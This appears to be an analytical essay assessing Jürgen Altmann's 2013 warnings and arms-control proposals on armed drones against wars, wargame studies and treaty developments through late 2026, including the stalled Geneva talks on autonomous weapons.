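Less than two weeks later, on 13 June, Israel opened a war against Iran with a surprise attack. According to JINSA, an American security institute, hundreds of Israeli agents in Iran and at headquarters had spent months preparing it. Drones that Israel had smuggled into the country hit air defences and missile launchers, while crewed jets carried out much of the bombing. The opening attacks killed the commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the chief of its general staff. *The Israel–Iran War*, published by the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, cites a press report that the agents also helped locate leaders and mobile launchers during the attack.

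This comes close to the surprise attack that Altmann feared, although crewed aircraft were essential to it. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and the fighting lasted twelve days but did not end the conflict. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026) included predictions that the war would resume, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Drones helped Israel exploit surprise in 2025, but its stated reason for going to war was Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. The attack is therefore better evidence for what drones can do at the start of a war than for the claim that they cause one.

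### India and Pakistan in May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed rivals to send large numbers of drones against each other. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites across the border. The first exchange included a large battle between crewed jets, in which India lost aircraft. India then used Israeli-made Harop drones against Pakistani air defences, and its government said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8 May. Pakistan's army claimed to have brought down 77 Indian drones by the following day.

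On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, Pakistan struck Indian bases in return, and the two sides agreed a ceasefire the same day. One of the bases India targeted, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it had met.

India opened this fighting with crewed aircraft and missiles, not drones. It had also sent crewed jets across the border in 2019, when Pakistan shot one down and captured the pilot. After the air battle, drones allowed both governments to keep attacking without risking more pilots, which fits Altmann's argument that drones lower the threshold for using force. But drones may also have given both sides an alternative to heavier strikes, and four days of fighting are too little evidence to tell which effect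 was larger.

The most dangerous step involved missiles, including cruise missiles, which Altmann's broad definition counts as uninhabited vehicles. The threat to nuclear command therefore partly matches his warning, but it came from a type of weapon much older than the drones he wanted states to stop.

### False signals while people still decide

The closest case to a false signal between nuclear rivals came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile flew over Pakistan for less than four minutes before crashing. Pakistan protested and demanded an inquiry but did not fire back. India admitted the accident two days later and eventually dismissed three officers.

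In November 2026 NATO faced several unclear incidents. In *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported on 11 November that at least four drones had entered Baltic airspace one night while Ukraine was attacking targets in Russia. Jets tried twice to stop one over Lithuania but failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Later that month two Russian missiles and a jet-powered drone entered south-eastern Poland. International Business Times' *Russian Missiles And Drone Land In Poland During Attack On Ukraine* (2026) reported that Warsaw suspected this was deliberate.

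Poland then asked its allies to consider shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine if they were heading for NATO countries. Safronov (2026) reported in *Poland Calls on NATO to Shoot Down Russian Missiles Over Ukraine* that the alliance wanted to avoid this step. Such incidents can therefore push governments towards riskier rules, even if no single drone starts a war.

In all these cases people had time to find out what had happened, or to hold back even though they did not know. In Altmann's two-fleet forecast, they would not have that time. No such clash has occurred, because large fleets of combat drones do not yet face each other under automatic control. The autonomous attacks documented so far took place in wars already under way.

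### Losing a drone and losing a crew

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone worth about 130 million dollars. This was a clearer test of what happens after a drone is lost. President Trump prepared air strikes on Iran, then called them off because he thought the expected deaths were disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead. Trump told reporters that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a crewed American aircraft flying nearby.

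The case supports an argument that Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, had published five months earlier. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, asked how American decision-makers would respond if a drone were shot down. The full study is Lin-Greenberg (2022), *Wargame of Drones*. He recruited 28 people with military experience, randomly divided them into seven teams, and gave each team thirty minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries. In the scenario, a missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams read that it was a drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane whose four occupants had died.

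All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, armed escorts or a show of force, and one agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance of a random division putting all three teams that favoured strikes in the crewed group would have been 1 in 35. A survey of 158 American officers also found milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had been rescued.

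Lin-Greenberg also compares two incidents from 2015. In October, Russia publicly ignored the loss of a drone over Turkey. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet in November, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. But the loss of a crew does not always lead to an attack. When North Korea shot down an American plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large naval force but did not strike.

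These findings weaken the idea that an incident with drones will easily escalate into war, but they do not refute Altmann's two-fleet argument. The teams discussed the loss of one unarmed aircraft for half an hour, whereas in Altmann's scenario each side would have seconds to react and could lose most of its fleet. The players were Americans with military backgrounds, and elected leaders might react differently. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if an opponent keeps shooting drones down.

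Lin-Greenberg's work also supports Altmann's claim about the threshold for using force. In another wargame, he found that players who expected little retaliation could be more willing to shoot at a rival's drones. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. These effects could cancel out if, for example, drones doubled the number of confrontations but halved the chance that each became a war. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know whether drones raise or lower the total risk of war.

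More drones were lost in 2026, but these losses were no better a test of the forecast. Iran claimed to have shot down an American MQ-9 near the Strait of Hormuz on 10 June, according to PressTV's *IRGC downs MQ-9 near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), and made further claims in August and September. DeCamp (2026), in *Iran Says It Shot Down Another US MQ-1 Drone*, noted that the Pentagon had acknowledged losing one MQ-1 some months earlier. By then the two countries had already fought a war, and the United States was blockading Iran's ports. A government already using force on this scale has less reason to treat the loss of a drone as a choice between peace and war.

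### Whether drones favour the attacker

Another objection is that drones are too easy to stop. In a 2022 article in *International Security* on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, Antonio Calcara and colleagues found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces. Azerbaijan's success in 2020 therefore owed much to Armenia's weak and poorly coordinated defences. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated that Ukraine lost about 90 percent of the drones it used in the first months after Russia's invasion. Constant observation from the air has since made it dangerous to gather troops for an assault, which often helps the defender.

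Drones may even calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg cites Thomas Mahnken and colleagues, who argue that reconnaissance drones can deter a surprise attack by revealing an opponent's preparations. This depends on both sides being able to see more and trusting the information they get.

These are good reasons to doubt that armed drones make conquest easier in general, but Altmann's argument requires only that a state can gain from striking first, even if its army cannot hold any ground. A drone that cannot help an army take a town may still destroy a bomber parked in the open. The June 2025 attacks showed large gains against targets whose owners were unprepared. Shelters, dispersed aircraft and better local defences would reduce those gains, for the same reason that a lower hit chance does in the two-fleet example.

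### No accidental war so far

No war between states is known to have begun because drones misinterpreted each other's actions. This is weak evidence against Altmann's forecast, because the conditions he described have hardly existed. Even if they had, such a war might be rare enough not to have happened yet. With a five percent chance each year since 2013, the chance of thirteen years without one would be about half.

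It is equally weak evidence in his favour. A rare accident may not happen for decades whether or not the danger is real, so supporters of the forecast could always say that the decisive test has not yet come. Close calls would be more useful evidence, especially cases in which an automated system recommended firing and a person refused, but armed forces have little reason to publish them. For example, the public learned only in the 1990s that a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had judged a missile alarm in September 1983 to be false.

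## The limits Altmann proposed and what became of them

In his 2013 article, Altmann proposed that states ban new armed uninhabited vehicles altogether, without waiting for a close call. He also worked out a second-best set of limits in case they refused. States have adopted almost none of these measures, and the treaties he hoped to build on no longer operate.

### A ban, or else a set of limits

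Under the full ban, states could have kept unarmed drones for reconnaissance and communications. To get a quick agreement, Altmann would also have let them keep weapons that were already widespread, including existing cruise and ballistic missiles. He would have exempted automatic weapons, such as torpedoes and close-range ship defences, that were in service by 2000 and attack easily recognised targets. Inspectors would have visited bases, test ranges and training sites to look for bomb bays, attachment points under wings and guns on ground robots.

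Such inspections would work for a Reaper but much less well for today's small quadcopters, because a soldier can strap an explosive charge to a commercial drone minutes before an attack. Until then, an inspector would find no weapon on the drone.

Only the four countries that already had armed drones would have had to give any up under the ban. Altmann did not expect them to agree soon, but he saw one hopeful sign: foreign troops were due to leave Afghanistan in 2014. He expected their departure to remove the urgent military motive for drone strikes, which was to protect American and British soldiers.

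That expectation was wrong. American troops stayed in Afghanistan until August 2021, and from 2014 the United States and Britain also used their drones against the Islamic State in Iraq. An American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad in January 2020, and another killed the leader of al-Qaeda in Kabul in July 2022, almost a year after the last American soldiers left.

If states rejected the full ban, Altmann wanted different rules for different vehicles.

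| Vehicle or use | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Autonomous attack | Ban, written into international humanitarian law |
| Uninhabited nuclear-weapon carriers | No new kinds; reduce existing missiles through nuclear disarmament |
| Space weapons | General ban |
| Vehicles that fly partly through the atmosphere and partly through space | Ban |
| Vehicles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m, armed or unarmed, military or civilian | Ban, with narrow exceptions such as searching damaged buildings |
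| Other remotely controlled armed aircraft | National ceilings, by weight class |
| Other remotely controlled armed ground vehicles | National ceilings, after those for aircraft |
| Armed surface boats | Informal restraint for the time being |
| Armed underwater vehicles | Leave to a wider agreement on navies |

Biological and chemical weapons needed no new rule because existing law already forbids putting them on uninhabited vehicles. ICRAC, the robot arms control committee Altmann co-founded, pointed this out in its summary of the article.

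Much of the list goes back to the committee's founding statement of 2009, which Altmann quoted in his interview the following year. The founders wanted governments to discuss bans on armed autonomous systems, nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robotic space weapons. For remotely controlled systems, they suggested limits on their range and weapons, and on stationing them where they threaten other states. The Berlin Statement, which Altmann helped draft at the committee's 2010 workshop, kept the bans and included limits on the numbers and capabilities of remotely controlled vehicles. Altmann signed it although he preferred a total ban.

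The philosopher Robert Sparrow, another of the founders, advocated limiting range. Sparrow (2009), in *Predators or Plowshares?*, wanted to stop states from keeping armed drones circling just outside a rival's borders, because such patrols would leave the rival very little time to judge whether an attack had begun. If limits on range and flight time proved impossible, he suggested a peacetime ban on armed drones within a certain distance of other countries. Altmann gave range a smaller role in 2013, because inspectors can measure it less easily than mass. Limits on range would also have done little to prevent Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, since lorries carried the short-range drones most of the way.

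### Why Altmann chose the CFE Treaty as his model

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) capped each of the two Cold War alliances at 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also capped tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. States exchanged data on their holdings and inspected each other's bases. Altmann had a working example of verified numerical limits in this treaty.

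The treaty also covered some vehicles without crews, because its negotiators had foreseen uninhabited combat vehicles and worded the definitions to apply whether or not anyone was on board. It defined a combat aircraft as any aeroplane armed and equipped to engage targets, with no minimum size. Read literally, this definition required a state at its ceiling to give up a fighter jet for every tiny armed drone it added.

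The limits covered tanks only if they weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 millimetres, and heavy armoured combat vehicles only if they weighed at least 6 tonnes and carried a gun of the same minimum calibre. They therefore did not cover a one-tonne robot with a machine gun. Altmann wanted new categories for these lighter vehicles, at least for those armed with a cannon and perhaps for those with a heavy machine gun.

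Altmann doubted that any government would trade a fighter for a small drone, so he proposed lighter classes for aircraft as well. He suggested dividing aeroplanes at empty masses of, for example, 100 and 1,000 kilograms, and helicopters at 50 and 500 kilograms. Inspectors would need little more than portable scales, which an earlier nuclear treaty already allowed. They could also use satellites, flights with cameras and access to sites with similar unarmed vehicles. For very small vehicles, he added magnifying equipment and short-notice inspections at civilian sites.

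### Three drones in his scheme

A Bayraktar TB2 weighs about 700 kilograms at take-off, including up to 150 kilograms of payload. That puts it in the middle aeroplane class, which covers empty weights between 100 and 1,000 kilograms.

A Shahed-136 is harder to classify. It weighs about 200 kilograms at launch, but without its warhead and fuel it is close to the 100-kilogram boundary between light and medium. Its category could therefore depend on whether inspectors weigh it with the warhead. A government might also argue that it is ammunition, because the CFE Treaty refers to aircraft that use weapons and the Shahed is itself the weapon. But Altmann's own definition of an armed vehicle rules out that argument.

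A small attack quadcopter weighs a kilogram or two without its battery and explosives, and its opposite motors are typically 0.3 to 0.45 metres apart. If states had set the minimum size at 0.5 metres, Altmann's ban would have covered most of these drones, along with many hobby camera drones. With a minimum of 0.2 metres, the quadcopter would have been legal and belonged to the lightest helicopter class.

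Altmann wanted the ceilings for the lighter classes to be no more than "a few times" those for full-sized aircraft. The revised CFE Treaty of 1999 would have allowed Russia 3,416 combat aircraft and 855 attack helicopters. If "a few times" means three, Russia could have had about 10,200 light armed aeroplanes and 2,600 light armed helicopters. President Putin claimed that Russia made 1.5 million drones in 2024, or about 4,100 a day. At that rate, Russian factories would reach the helicopter ceiling in about fifteen hours if they made only armed quadcopters, and both ceilings together in just over three days.

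The CFE ceilings limit what a state holds at any one time, not what it builds in a year. An army that uses up its drones as fast as they arrive could therefore launch a million of them and stay below the ceiling. Altmann's scheme suits aircraft that armed forces keep for years, such as the Reaper. Even the United States bought only a few hundred Reapers, and they are large enough for inspectors to count on an airfield. Small drones are closer to ammunition, which the CFE Treaty never limited.

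### Krishnan's objections and the lost link

The political scientist Armin Krishnan had argued in his 2009 book *Killer Robots* that a ban on autonomous weapons would not work. He thought that states were unlikely to agree to one, and that inspectors could check compliance only by examining the robots' control software and memory, which no armed force would allow. He also argued that the West should take the lead in such weapons because other countries would not show restraint.

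Sparrow had described the same difficulty with software. Two drones with identical engines, sensors and weapons can have very different abilities depending on their programs. Engineers can also develop a new program in a simulation and load it later, leaving nothing for an inspector to see on a test range.

Krishnan suggested milder rules. An autonomous weapon would attack only inside a marked area that reconnaissance had found to contain nothing but military targets, and armies would not use it among civilians. Its range and firepower would be limited, a switch would disable it after some time or if it permanently lost contact, and it would not use learning software. Altmann replied that refugees might walk into the marked area after the check, so someone would have to keep watching it, which would cancel much of the advantage of autonomy. He added that a ban on learning software would require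 the same intrusive checks that Krishnan had rejected. Krishnan nevertheless signed the Berlin Statement, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons.

Altmann accepted that it was hard to prove in advance that a drone had no autonomous mode, since operators might switch to it with a single command. He proposed checking afterwards, as investigators do with many other rules of war. States would record all sensor, communication and control data around every attack and give them to the International Committee of the Red Cross, which could verify that a person had made the decision. The idea came from Peter Asaro, another of the robot committee's founders. Altmann thought states might accept it because the Red Cross is strictly neutral, already visits prisoners of war in confidence and would not need to see the software.

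The proposal works best while the drone stays connected to its control station. A drone on an optical fibre sends pictures until impact, so the station has a complete record. If a drone with target lock loses its signal, the station still has a record of which vehicle the pilot marked, but not of whether the software then followed that vehicle or switched to another. The explosion usually destroys the drone's own memory.

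If a drone searches for its own target after losing contact, the station has no record of how it chose the target. A state that wanted to cheat could let its drones attack autonomously and blame the missing data on enemy jamming. In the 2010 interview, Altmann called for remotely controlled systems to destroy themselves if communication failed. That rule would close this loophole, but it would also let the enemy defeat every radio-controlled drone by jamming it, the problem that led armies to adopt target lock.

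The number of attacks is another obstacle. Altmann was thinking of drones like the Reaper, whose crews might carry out a few strikes a week. The Red Cross could not examine records from hundreds of thousands of quadcopters a month, but it could check a sample or investigate particular complaints.

### What happened to the treaties

The CFE Treaty was already in trouble when Altmann chose it as his model. Russia had suspended its participation in 2007, and a 1999 revision never entered into force because NATO members refused to ratify it while Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty. Moscow blamed NATO's enlargement, and drones played no visible part.

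In the dispute over the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, Russia accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its conventionally armed drones, which Russia classed as cruise missiles. The treaty's wording gave this claim some support. It defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and its ban on medium-range ground-launched missiles included those with conventional weapons. The United States replied that its drones were not missiles because they were reusable aircraft that return and land.

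This was one of several Russian counter-charges. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 over a different dispute, about a Russian ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, which it said had flown further than the treaty allowed. The counter-charge still shows that Altmann was right to worry about definitions.

The New START treaty of 2010, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, has a more direct connection with drones. Altmann had feared that nuclear-armed drones would undermine it. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he complained that drones had attacked Russian bomber bases with Western help while the United States was asking to inspect such sites. Those drones carried conventional explosives, and Putin's wider grievance was Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

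Russia has also built the kind of weapon Altmann wanted to rule out. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Putin presented it in 2018 and announced in October 2025 that it had run on its reactor in a test. New START did not limit it, because the treaty's ceilings covered only ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Altmann's fear of uncrewed bombers has not come true so far, as the new American B-21 flies with a crew.

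States have not agreed on a ban on space weapons either. The United States promised in April 2022 to stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and 155 countries backed a similar call in the UN General Assembly that December. The call is not binding and covers only tests of one kind of weapon.

### Export controls

The main export agreement for drones is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which 34 countries had joined by 2013. Its members promise that they will only rarely export drones that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and that they will consider the risk of misuse before selling smaller ones with the same range. Altmann thought it useful but inadequate, because it left out some producers and did not limit the members' own forces.

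The record supports Altmann. The TB2 and the Shahed both carry far less than 500 kilograms, so neither falls under the strictest rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and Iran and China are not members. The United States has loosened its reading of the rules. It decided in 2020 to treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres per hour more leniently, and in 2025 to consider exports of large drones much as it does those of crewed aircraft.

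States did adopt one small measure close to Altmann's proposals. He had suggested checking whether the UN Register of Conventional Arms, in which governments report their arms trade, should state explicitly that it includes armed vehicles without crews. In 2016 the register's category for combat aircraft was changed to mention unmanned ones explicitly. But reporting remains voluntary, and the register sets no limits on arms.

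### Talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have given most of their attention to autonomous attack. Since 2014 they have discussed it in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which deals with weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The choice of forum narrowed the discussion mainly to humanitarian law and human control, and there has been no comparable negotiation on Altmann's proposed ceilings on remotely controlled drones.

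Support for rules is broad. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to turn this support into negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a plan, backed by 50 states, for 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN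 talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed.

The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), delegates who wanted a treaty had given up the promise of a binding protocol by two in the morning on the last night, but their draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to these words, and they were gone by half past three. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies also reported a weakened result. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but left open whether it would be binding.

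Løvold concludes that supporters of a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. In 2013 Altmann cited the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as precedents, which campaigners had won over military interests. States concluded both treaties outside the Geneva convention and without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous attack might discourage some buyers and suppliers, but it would not bind the leading producers, whose agreement Altmann considered essential to preventing an arms race. The precedents have also weakened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine ban treaty since December 2025 because they fear Russia.

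### American policy

The United States prefers national rules. A Pentagon directive of 2012, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and special review of certain autonomous weapons. It does not include Altmann's central demand that a person decide on each attack. Another problem is that people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

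The Pentagon has also resisted restrictions from its suppliers. Anthropic, an AI company, sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported.

Sparrow warned in 2009 that the United States had little reason to negotiate while it was so far ahead, and thought rivals might challenge its lead over the next two or three decades. Rivals have challenged it sooner, with cheap drones, and the United States has responded by expanding its own forces. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term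 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command is due to begin initial operations by October 2027, a year before the Geneva talks are supposed to produce their text.
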